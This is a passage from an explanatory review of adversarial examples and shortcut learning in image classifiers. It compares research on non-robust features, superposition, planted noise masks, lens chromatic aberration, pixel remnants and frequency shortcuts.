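The permuted set is good evidence that standard perturbations change patterns that predict labels in real photographs. By contrast, Nakkiran designed his perturbations to exploit flaws specific to one network.

He suspected that an ordinary attack, which changes a picture in whatever way moves the network towards "frog", also adds real frog-like patterns. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design as the target network but different random starting values. At each step, his attack lowered the sum of the target network's loss for the wrong label, "frog", and the ten networks' average loss for the correct label, "dog". A loss is high when a network's output is far from a given label. A change that pushes all eleven networks towards "frog" lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the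 attack favours changes that affect only the target.

With changes of length up to 2.5, his perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ordinary ones. When he tried the same perturbations on a newly trained network, the ordinary ones produced the intended wrong answer 82.5% of the time and his only 1.7%. He also built a permuted set with each kind. A network trained on the set with ordinary perturbations gave the correct label for 33.2% of normal test pictures and the shifted label for 27.3%. A network trained on the set with his perturbations gave the correct label for 2.8% and the shifted label for 70.8%, so it had learned the visible rule and almost nothing else.

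Nakkiran also described a task in which, he argues, the data contain no non-robust features. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed the network's classification of almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was still robust, so the weakness came from fitting the mislabelled pictures.

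His objection to the definition of a non-robust feature bears most directly on whether such features belong to the data. For any robust feature, such as a measure of ear shape, one can write down another function that gives the same value on every natural photograph but a very different value on slightly altered ones. This function is useful and non-robust under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, although nothing in the photographs distinguishes it from the robust one. Every dataset therefore has "non-robust features", and whether they matter depends on which functions networks learn.

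Engstrom and colleagues reply that both kinds of adversarial example can exist, but that fixing flaws in networks will not remove the problem as long as some perturbations work by changing useful features. They also deny that the dataset alone is responsible, since a useful pattern in the data might be learnable only by certain network designs.

### How common the two kinds are

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how often ordinary attacks produce each kind. The researchers trained four extra networks with the same design as the target and measured how much their average output changed when a picture was perturbed. They scaled the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as between ordinary pictures from the two classes involved. On CIFAR-10, 40% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3/255,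 but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. Successful attacks under the smaller limit thus often exploit flaws of one network, while those under the larger limit nearly always change something that several networks respond to.

The two kinds also respond differently to image changes and to training. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but pictures made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time. Developers can also reduce one weakness without changing the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training procedure that favours network settings whose loss stays low when the settings change slightly, cut the share of perturbations scoring below 0.1 from 40% to 16% at the 3/255 limit. But the average length of change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared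 with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

A high score only shows that networks of one design share a response, which could in principle be a shared flaw. Retraining is the better check, and here its results are consistent with the score. A network trained on a permuted set made by Nakkiran's method classified 7.8% of test pictures correctly, while one trained on an ordinary permuted set classified 33.4% correctly.

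### Usefulness under four training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that even transferable non-robust features should be called useful. Earlier experiments measured usefulness only under supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a meaningless pattern in training pictures to make a classifier give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They therefore argue that a feature is not useful merely because it helps a network classify. They propose that useful features, such as those people use, should work under many training methods.

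They treat a feature as a filter $g$, which turns a picture into one that contains only that feature. A training method $T$ then produces an encoder $f_T^{(g)}$ from the filtered pictures. To find out what the encoder has learned, they use a linear probe: they freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier $p$, which can only add up the encoder's output numbers with different weights. The usefulness of $g$ under $T$ is the accuracy of the best such probe,

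$$U(g,\mathcal{D},T)=\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,p\big(f_T^{(g)}(x)\big)=y\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Some training methods give worse encoders than others even on ordinary pictures, so Li and colleagues divide this accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with unfiltered pictures, $U(\mathcal{D},T)$. A feature's cross-paradigm relative usefulness is its worst result over all the methods in a set $\mathcal{T}$:

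$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \frac{U(g,\mathcal{D},T)}{U(\mathcal{D},T)} .$$

Their set has four methods, three of which train the encoder without labels. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. Masked-image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to a picture. The fourth method is ordinary supervised learning.

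Li and colleagues used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories. The procedure alters one picture until it produces the same response in a network's internal layer as another picture does. The table gives the relative usefulness they report, with the lowest value in each row on the right.

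| Pictures | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.074 |

For Tiny-ImageNet, the minimums Li and colleagues report do not match their entries. They give 0.134 for non-robust features, although the contrastive entry is 0.074, and 0.672 for robust features, although no entry is below 0.691. Either the minimums or some of the entries must be wrong, but the gap between robust and non-robust features is large either way.

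On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features are slightly more useful than the robust ones under supervised learning but much less useful under the other three methods. The low scores do not mean that the encoders learned nothing. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, which gives a relative usefulness somewhat above 0.1.

### Robust features that lose their robustness

The same researchers also questioned the robustified set, which had seemed to produce a fairly robust network after ordinary training. They tested it with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than the usual one. In the published version, a supervised network trained on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures classified 15.7% of test pictures correctly under the usual attack and 3.7% under AutoAttack, with changes of length up to 0.5. A later version of the paper raises the AutoAttack figure to 18.9% and limits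 the strongest claim to networks trained by methods other than supervised learning. Its appendix shows that such results depend on the training recipe, with accuracy under attack rising from 8.2% to 19.5% when random flips and crops were used during training.

Training without labels gave worse results. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, a contrastive encoder trained on robustified pictures had 0.23% accuracy, about the same as one trained on ordinary pictures (0.22%). The masked-image and diffusion encoders stayed below 3%.

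*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers the explanation that a dataset cannot force a network to use robust features, because a network can pick up the same visible content through many brittle measurements. The researchers trained a network on robustified pictures and then used its internal layer to build another set by the same procedure. If the network had relied on robust features, the new pictures should have looked like the classes in their labels. Instead they mostly looked like the pictures they started from, as non-robust sets do. The explanation agrees with Nakkiran's point that a robust feature and a non-robust one can have the same values on natural photographs.

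### Whether another training method is a test for shortcuts

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only under the training method that produced them. One objection is that they extracted the features in the table from a supervised network, so supervised learning unsurprisingly makes the best use of them.

They partly answer this in an appendix, where they extracted non-robust features from encoders trained by the other three methods and built the altered pictures from random noise. Contrastive features gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised learning. This supports their view well, because training on labels should lead a network to use patterns that predict them. The evidence from masked-image features is less clear, since they gave 22.2% under masked-image modelling and 21.7% under contrastive learning.

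Another problem with the main comparison is that the robust and non-robust pictures differ in how much they were changed as well as in the kind of feature. The researchers put no limit on changes to the robust pictures, so the robust features fill the whole picture. They limited changes to the non-robust CIFAR-10 pictures to an L2 distance of 0.5, so each one still looks like the unrelated picture it started from. A supervised network can learn to ignore that visible content because it doesn't predict the labels, but an encoder trained without labels has no labels to learn this from. Ignoring the perturbation would add at most 0.25 to a masked-image model's squared error, summed over 3,072 pixel values, so the model gains very little from learning the pattern. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how faint the non-robust features are rather than how little information they carry about the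 label.

Even without these problems, the experiment would show only that the features fail under another training method, not that they fail under a shift in the data. Li and colleagues changed what the network was trained to do but still tested it on ordinary pictures from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features are shortcuts on the shift-based definition.

The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a thin line in a photograph of a machine part reliably indicates a crack, whatever the camera or factory. An inspector could rely on the line, but it would fail the cross-paradigm test if a masked-image model did not learn to represent it, which may happen because the line covers so few pixels. Grass under a cow could pass the test, because it covers much of the picture and all four methods would probably learn to represent it, but it does not help identify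 a cow on a beach.

The planted pattern is also a poor comparison for non-robust features. It predicts its label only because someone added it to the training pictures, whereas non-robust features helped networks classify unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues come close to the perception-based definition by treating the features people use as the model of truly useful ones. Their results show that a network's training method strongly affects which non-robust features it learns, but this doesn't make those features shortcuts in the shift-based sense.

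### Superposition

Researchers who study the inside of networks have proposed superposition as another source of weakness. A network's layer outputs a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A network often seems to represent a feature as a direction in this space. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

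Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length one, so that the layer's output is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is usually small because only a few features are active in any one picture, but an adversary can make it large by changing many features slightly. For example, suppose 100 features unrelated to frogs each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, and the adversary can change any feature by at most 0.1. Changing "frog" directly raises its reading by 0.1. Changing the other 100 as well raises it by another $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$.

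If this is how perturbations work, a network can be vulnerable to them without using any feature people can't see. It might classify images by ears and fur, as people do, but store those features in directions that overlap with many others. The perturbations would then work because of how the network stores its features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. Such a model stores more features when each one is rarer in the training data, so they controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rare the features were. They trained 30 models and attacked each with changes one tenth as long as an average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features in pairs pointing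 in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the toy models more robust and also reduced their superposition.

In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition. They compared ResNet18 networks trained adversarially at different strengths on ImageNet. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few directions chosen from a large set. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether robustness followed, a limit they acknowledge.

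They also say they can't think of anything else that would make the rebuilding easier, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests another possible reason. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features remain to rebuild, whether or not interference had caused the weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that untested confounds limit what the measure shows about feature count and interference.

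Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task where each input holds several amounts of evidence for each class and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They could therefore work out the right answer after any change to an input. The networks had to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. An attack found perturbations that closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between class directions (similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial example.

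They then added a narrow layer to vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of patches. On CIFAR-10, with only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Reducing the layer to two dimensions also cut ordinary accuracy from 89% to 59%. Interference in the last layer therefore explains attacks on heavily compressed networks well, but the evidence is much weaker for networks with more dimensions. These measurements do not cover earlier layers, where features may also interfere. The researchers claim that superposition is enough to create adversarial weakness, but not that all such weakness requires it.

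### What each explanation predicts about transfer

These explanations differ over which networks the same perturbation should fool, and over what a new network should learn from it.

| Source of the weakness | Perturbations should transfer | A new network trained on them should classify real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive features in the data (Ilyas and colleagues) | Between networks that learn the same features | Yes, if it can learn those features |
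| Flaws of one network (Nakkiran) | Hardly at all | No |
| Features tied to a training method (Li and colleagues) | Between designs, but hardly between training methods | Mainly if the same method trains it |
| Interference between stored features (Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues) | Between networks that arrange their features similarly | Only if it arranges them similarly |

Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This is evidence against explaining non-robust features by the data alone, since all the networks learned from the same dataset. It is compatible with the milder claim of Engstrom and colleagues, who allow that different networks pick up different features.

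The gap also depends on how the researchers compute the attack. A standard contrastive attack lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they removed the random alterations and an extra output layer and pushed the encoder's output away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.2%. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) argues that attacks transfer even more widely, from neural networks to classifiers that use hand-designed features. If that holds up, dependence on the training method can't be the whole explanation.

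*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed on normally trained ones, including between vision transformers and convolutional networks. If transfer came only from non-robust features, these perturbations should transfer less, because adversarial training discourages the use of such features. They may be changing robust features that most networks use. Transfer alone is therefore not evidence that a perturbation contains non-robust features.

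Stevinson and colleagues came closest to separating the data from how a network stores them. They kept the rule for the right answer fixed and varied only which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations made the networks arrange their features almost identically, 98% transferred. The interference account predicts this rise, but the experiment doesn't fully exclude the explanation that non-robust features belong to the data, because correlated inputs also make the evidence for one class a weak clue to another.

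The permuted set is harder to explain by interference. If a perturbation only disturbs how one network detects frogs, it is unclear why a new network trained on perturbed dogs should recognise real frogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", where a circuit is a part of a network that computes something specific, but they do not test this. One test would be to make permuted sets from networks with different amounts of superposition, but the same training data and similar accuracy, and compare how well new networks learn from them. If interference is responsible, new networks should learn less from the perturbations of networks with less superposition, whereas they should still learn from those perturbations if they contain predictive features of the photographs.

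## Invisible patterns planted in images, left by cameras or found in benchmarks

It is hard to judge whether a non-robust feature is a shortcut because nobody knows what it measures. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding their own faint pattern to training pictures. They then know what the pattern is, which pictures contain it, and that it has nothing to do with the objects shown.

### A planted noise mask

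Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, planted such patterns in CIFAR-10. They trained networks to distinguish the two classes in every possible pair, such as frogs and ships. For each class they generated one mask of random noise and added it to 30% of that class's training pictures. Every masked frog carried the same noise, so a network could learn to recognise that noise. The masks were meant to resemble the subtle distortion of a camera lens. Their values had a standard deviation of 0.05, which is 5% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

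A rough calculation shows why a network can easily detect a mask that people barely notice. Suppose the network subtracts the average brightness from each of a picture's 3,072 numbers, multiplies each result by the matching number in the mask, and adds up the products. A mask in the picture raises the total by about $3072\times0.05^2\approx7.7$. If the values in the rest of the picture vary by about 0.25, they contribute a random amount of only about $\sqrt{3072}\times0.25\times0.05\approx0.7$. The mask's faint effects on individual pixels add up to a detectable total, much like the 400 weak clues in the earlier illustration.

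Dagaev and colleagues tested the networks on three versions of the test pictures. Accuracy, which they plotted but did not list, was very high when every picture carried the mask of its own class and low when every picture carried the mask of the other class. The networks still did well on pictures without a mask, because the unmasked training pictures had taught them to tell frogs from ships, but a misleading mask could override this ability.

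The planted mask is a shortcut under both definitions, at least if the designers want the network to work on pictures that carry no mask or the wrong one. An i.i.d. test would have missed the problem. The researchers could design a test to reveal it only because they knew to swap the masks.

For cases where nobody knows, they propose a rule of thumb. Image recognition took evolution millions of years and engineers decades, so a trivial solution is probably too good to be true. They use a very small network, with a single layer of four filters before its output, to find pictures that have a trivial solution. If this network gives the right answer $y_i$ for picture $x_i$ with probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$, the picture gets the weight

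$$w_i = 1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

when they train the large network. Pictures that the small network finds easy then count for little.

Dagaev and colleagues' journal version (2023) reports that a simple classifier given only these weights correctly identified 90.4% of pictures as masked or unmasked. With weights from a large network, it was right for 70.1%, no better than always answering "unmasked". After training with the small network's weights, the large network had similarly high accuracy on all three test sets.

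The journal version also suggests comparing a small and a large network to warn of possible shortcuts. On handwritten digits whose colour indicated the correct label, the large network scored 99.9% and the small one 97.0%. On ordinary digits, the large network's accuracy fell to 38.4%.

The rule can mislead because some good features are also simple. A banana's colour is a good guide to its ripeness, and a tiny network could learn to use it. Dagaev and colleagues found that their method helped less for pairs that are easy to tell apart, possibly because the small network had learned something legitimate about them. A simple solution is therefore a reason to look for a shift that would break it, but not proof that one exists.

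### A lens defect that gives away position

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found a pattern that nobody had planted but that they could trace to a physical cause. They wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs, so they cut two square patches from the same photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. If one patch shows a cat's eye and the other its ear, anyone who recognises the cat can tell where the second patch belongs. The researchers hoped that the network would have to learn to recognise objects too.

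The researchers expected that lines and textures running from one patch into the next would reveal the answer, so they left a gap of about half a patch's width between patches and moved each patch randomly by up to seven pixels. But chromatic aberration still led the network to treat some patches as similar to patches from the same place in other photographs, whatever the patches showed.

A lens bends light of different wavelengths by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, one colour channel, commonly green, comes out slightly smaller than the others, as if someone had shrunk it towards the centre of the picture. Suppose that a point lies at position $r$, measured from the centre, in the red and blue channels. In the green channel it lies at $(1-\varepsilon)r$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, so the green copy is displaced by

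$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r-r=-\varepsilon\, r .$$

The displacement points towards the centre and grows with distance from it. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.002, for example, a point 250 pixels from the centre would have its green copy half a pixel closer to the centre. Edges then have a thin green fringe on one side and a magenta one (red plus blue) on the other. A network can use the direction and width of these fringes to estimate where on the lens a patch was. Having done this for both patches, it can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

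To check this explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the absolute position of a single patch. It did poorly overall but surprisingly well on some photographs. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

One of their fixes removes the difference between green and magenta. It describes that difference by the row of numbers $a=[-1,2,-1]$ for red, green and blue, and multiplies every pixel by the matrix

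$$B = I-\frac{a^{\mathsf T}a}{a\,a^{\mathsf T}} .$$

This subtracts the part of the pixel's colour that lies along $a$. For example, a greenish pixel with red 0.4, green 0.6 and blue 0.4 becomes grey, with all three values at about 0.47. The photographs look almost unchanged, but on the best tenth the position network's error rose from 0.255 to 0.321, which removes a little more than half of its advantage over guessing the centre. Some of the remaining advantage may come from content, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph, and some from selecting the best tenth.

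The other fix randomly discards two of the three colour channels in each patch and replaces them with faint noise, so the network cannot compare channels. Networks trained with the two fixes scored 45.7 and 46.3 out of 100 at finding objects in photographs on the Pascal VOC 2007 benchmark, compared with 39.8 for the same design without this earlier training. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later blurred only the colour and kept the brightness intact. This is a good compromise because human vision is much less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, which also helps explain why people overlook the fringes.

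Chromatic aberration is a processing artefact, a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument records the world. The fringes do indicate where a patch was, and they could be good evidence of whether a photograph has been cropped. Whether they are a shortcut under the shift-based definition depends on what counts as the intended shift. The fringes would predict position just as well in new photographs from the same kinds of camera. But the designers wanted a network that would be useful for finding objects, and a patch's place on the lens is little help with that task. To match the researchers' own view that this was a shortcut, the definition therefore has to allow for a change of task as well as a change of data.

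### Camera traces in newer encoders

Networks trained on far more photographs still pick up traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to predict how a picture had been processed. With the best encoders trained on pictures and captions, the classifier picked the correct JPEG compression level out of six more than 80% of the time.

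Results for predicting the make of camera are harder to interpret, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. The classifier still picked the right make out of nine more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on pictures and captions, and more than 30% of the time for some. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

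These results show that the encoders' outputs contain the traces, but not that other programs use them. To test whether they do, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by its most similar training pictures. They arranged for the test picture to share its compression level with training pictures either of its own class or of other classes. This design, close to that of the planted mask experiment, produced the gains and losses in accuracy mentioned earlier. The researchers chose these arrangements to be extreme, and say only that such cases may occur in practice. Their experiments suggest that encoders trained on captions are especially sensitive to the traces because they are trained without strong alterations to the pictures.

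### Five per cent of the pixels

Researchers knew what the pattern was in the mask and lens examples, but in ordinary benchmarks they usually have to infer from a network's behaviour that it uses something people cannot recognise. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which occurs when a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions of a picture that contain nothing meaningful to people. Their participants could hardly classify CIFAR-10 pictures with 95% of the pixels blanked out.

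The researchers chose the pixels by removing the others one at a time, each time dropping the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. The last 5%, about 51 of 1,024 pixels, kept their original colours. On average, the network's confidence was slightly higher for these remnants than for the whole pictures.

To check whether the high confidence was just a quirk of a network that had never seen blanked-out pictures, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone and tested them on the remnants of test pictures. They did the same for ImageNet, keeping 10% of the pixels. The new network named the right category for 71.4% of pictures, compared with about 77% for the original network on whole pictures. Some of the ImageNet remnants contained things people would recognise, such as the bamboo around a giant panda, while others looked meaningless.

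From this they argue that the patterns are "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark". The remnants consist of unmodified pixels, unlike adversarial examples. What a network learns from them also works on new images, so this is not overfitting, which would lower the test score. They largely blame the benchmarks, which reward a network for using these patterns, and conclude that better training data are needed.

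The problem with the retraining step is that a network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep, in both the training and test pictures, and its choice may reveal its answer. For example, if it tended to keep pixels along the top edge for aeroplanes and in the middle for frogs, a new network could learn to identify the class from the positions of the remaining pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can leak the class, and that this leak is significant for popular methods of selecting pixels. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network predicted, not the true class. That stops the true label from leaking but not the network's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time.

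Their own results suggest that this happened. The table gives the accuracy of new networks of three designs on CIFAR-10 test pictures, grouped by the network that had chosen the pixels.

| Training and test pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% chosen by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
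| 5% chosen by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 5% chosen at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, rather than which one learned from them. A ResNet20 was more accurate with the 5% of pixels a ResNet18 had chosen than with whole pictures. We would expect this if the pixels convey the choosing network's answer, but it is hard to explain if they are just a sample of the benchmark's statistics.

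For the same reason, the remnants' good results on shifted pictures are only weak evidence that the patterns survive the shift as well as anything else in the pictures. Carter and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the test pictures. New ResNet18s trained on remnants scored 75.3% on remnants of these pictures, and ordinary ResNet18s scored 75.1% on the whole corrupted pictures. But the original network had again used each whole picture to choose the pixels, so the similar scores may only mean that the new networks repeated its answers.

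The randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem because their selection does not depend on the picture. They still allowed about 50% accuracy, five times the rate expected from guessing, so even a few pixels contain a good deal of real information about the class. Carter and colleagues did not ask people to classify the random pixels. People did slightly better than guessing on the pixels that were not chosen at random, presumably because colours such as sky blue narrow down the options.

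In another experiment, they trained and tested networks with a random 20% of each picture's pixels blanked out, so that no answer could depend on a few particular pixels. For ResNet18, accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, while accuracy on the corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10-C rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. This fits the view that relying on small sets of pixels reduces accuracy when image quality varies. However, blanking out pixels is itself a kind of noise, so the training may simply have prepared the networks for some of the corruptions.

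### When a shifted test set contains the same pattern

Research on frequency shortcuts shows that a test on shifted data can mislead. A frequency shortcut is a small set of image frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* trained networks on ten ImageNet classes, then tested them on paintings, cartoons, sketches, toys and other renditions of related things. For example, networks that had learned zebras were tested on horses, and those that had learned container ships on fishing vessels. For some classes, reliance on a few frequencies lowered accuracy. For others, the networks did well because the new pictures happened to contain the same textures or shapes as the training images, which the paper calls "a false sense of generalization".

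Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended this work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that a trained network could use to recognise it. They counted the class as subject to a shortcut if the network recognised enough of its pictures from those frequencies alone. They found such classes in both convolutional networks and transformers. The frequencies mostly correspond to textures, which people can see in principle but would not easily pick out in the pictures.

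The shortcuts helped on shifted test sets that largely preserve texture and hurt on renditions such as drawings and sculptures. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider which shortcuts their test sets contain. A shifted set can only reveal reliance on features that the shift changes. If a network classifies elephants by skin texture, photographs taken by other people in other years will probably not expose this, but line drawings will.

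Whether the good results on texture-preserving sets are "false" depends on what the designers want. If they intend a network only for photographs, and texture keeps predicting the class in every kind of photograph the network is given, then texture is not a shortcut under the shift-based definition. Anyone who still calls the network's success false is applying the perception-based definition or assuming that the designers also care about drawings. That assumption is often fair, because researchers usually run these tests to learn whether a network is robust to changes in general, and success on one set with unchanged texture is weak evidence of that.

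### Why networks use these features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network might use an invisible pattern because it is easy to extract, and not only because it predicts the label better than anything visible does. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

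They made artificial data from two features, a core feature $z_c$ and a potential shortcut $z_s$. The predictivity of each is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is +1 or −1. Each input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Making $\alpha_s$ larger makes the shortcut more available without making it any more informative. A statistically optimal classifier would allow for the difference in scale and use the features according to what they say about the label.

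When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, neural networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias grew with the number of layers. It also appeared in a standard image network trained to classify pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network relied more on the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one was more informative, which may help explain why networks rely on image backgrounds.

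A feature can be available to a network without being visible to a person. Hermann and colleagues treat repeating a feature across the input as one way to make it more available. The planted noise mask covers every pixel, so it is very available to a network that can add up thousands of small values, but people looking at the picture see only slight graininess.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found a stronger version of this preference. Their data includes a "perfect stable feature" that always gives the right answer, so a model could ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One is the stable feature, which equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is the shortcut, which is ten times larger but matches the label's sign in only 90% of training examples. The other 298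 are random noise.

They trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 such examples, and it classified all of them correctly. They then tested it on data where the large number, the shortcut, had the wrong sign 90% of the time. The model classified fewer than 40% of these examples correctly, including about 90% of those where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and about 30% of the others. A model that used only the perfect feature would have classified every example correctly in both sets.

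This happens because the usual training loss keeps falling as margins grow. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Earlier work had shown that when a linear model can classify all the training examples correctly, training approaches the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

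The perfect feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, except on the examples where it is wrong. The model can correct those by memorising their noise. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with 1,000 noise values, and the shortcut is misleading in only ten. By a rough calculation, a weight of about 0.3 on the shortcut and tiny weights on the noise will usually give every example the required margin. The squares of these weights add up to about 0.4, compared with 1 for the perfect feature, although the noise weights are useless on new examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest weights depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the misleading examples are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough.

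To fix this, they change the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes a certain size, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In their linear example, which has fewer input numbers than training examples, a model can give every example exactly the same margin only by using the perfect feature alone. They report that these losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

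Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that linear models were relatively unbiased. The two results are probably compatible, because Hermann and colleagues used inputs that contain only the two features and no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

Puli and colleagues' example also exposes a problem with the formula quoted earlier from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Under that formula, a spurious feature must add information about the answer in training that the core feature lacks. In the example, the core feature already determines the answer, so the large number adds no information and is not spurious under the formula. Yet the model relied on the large number and failed when it changed. The large number is spurious under the verbal version of the shift-based definition, which does not require the feature to add information.

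By the same argument, a network's reliance on an invisible pattern over visible ones is weak evidence that people have missed something useful. The network may use the pattern because it is easy to extract, even when visible features predict the label perfectly. Photographs of animals usually contain visible features that predict the label almost perfectly, since people can name the animal on sight. But when experts cannot give the answer at all from the same image, a network that succeeds must be using something they do not.

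## Sex in retinal photographs and weak hearts in electrocardiograms

Doctors can't tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but neural networks usually can. Networks can also detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors don't normally use to measure pumping strength.

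These are the strongest cases for treating an imperceptible feature as legitimate signal, partly because of where their labels come from. The patient's sex comes from a record and the heart's pumping strength from an ultrasound scan, so a label can be correct even if nobody could see it in the photograph or the electrocardiogram. In benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, people chose the labels by looking at the pictures, so they can nearly always see something that justifies the label.

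### Predicting sex from the retina

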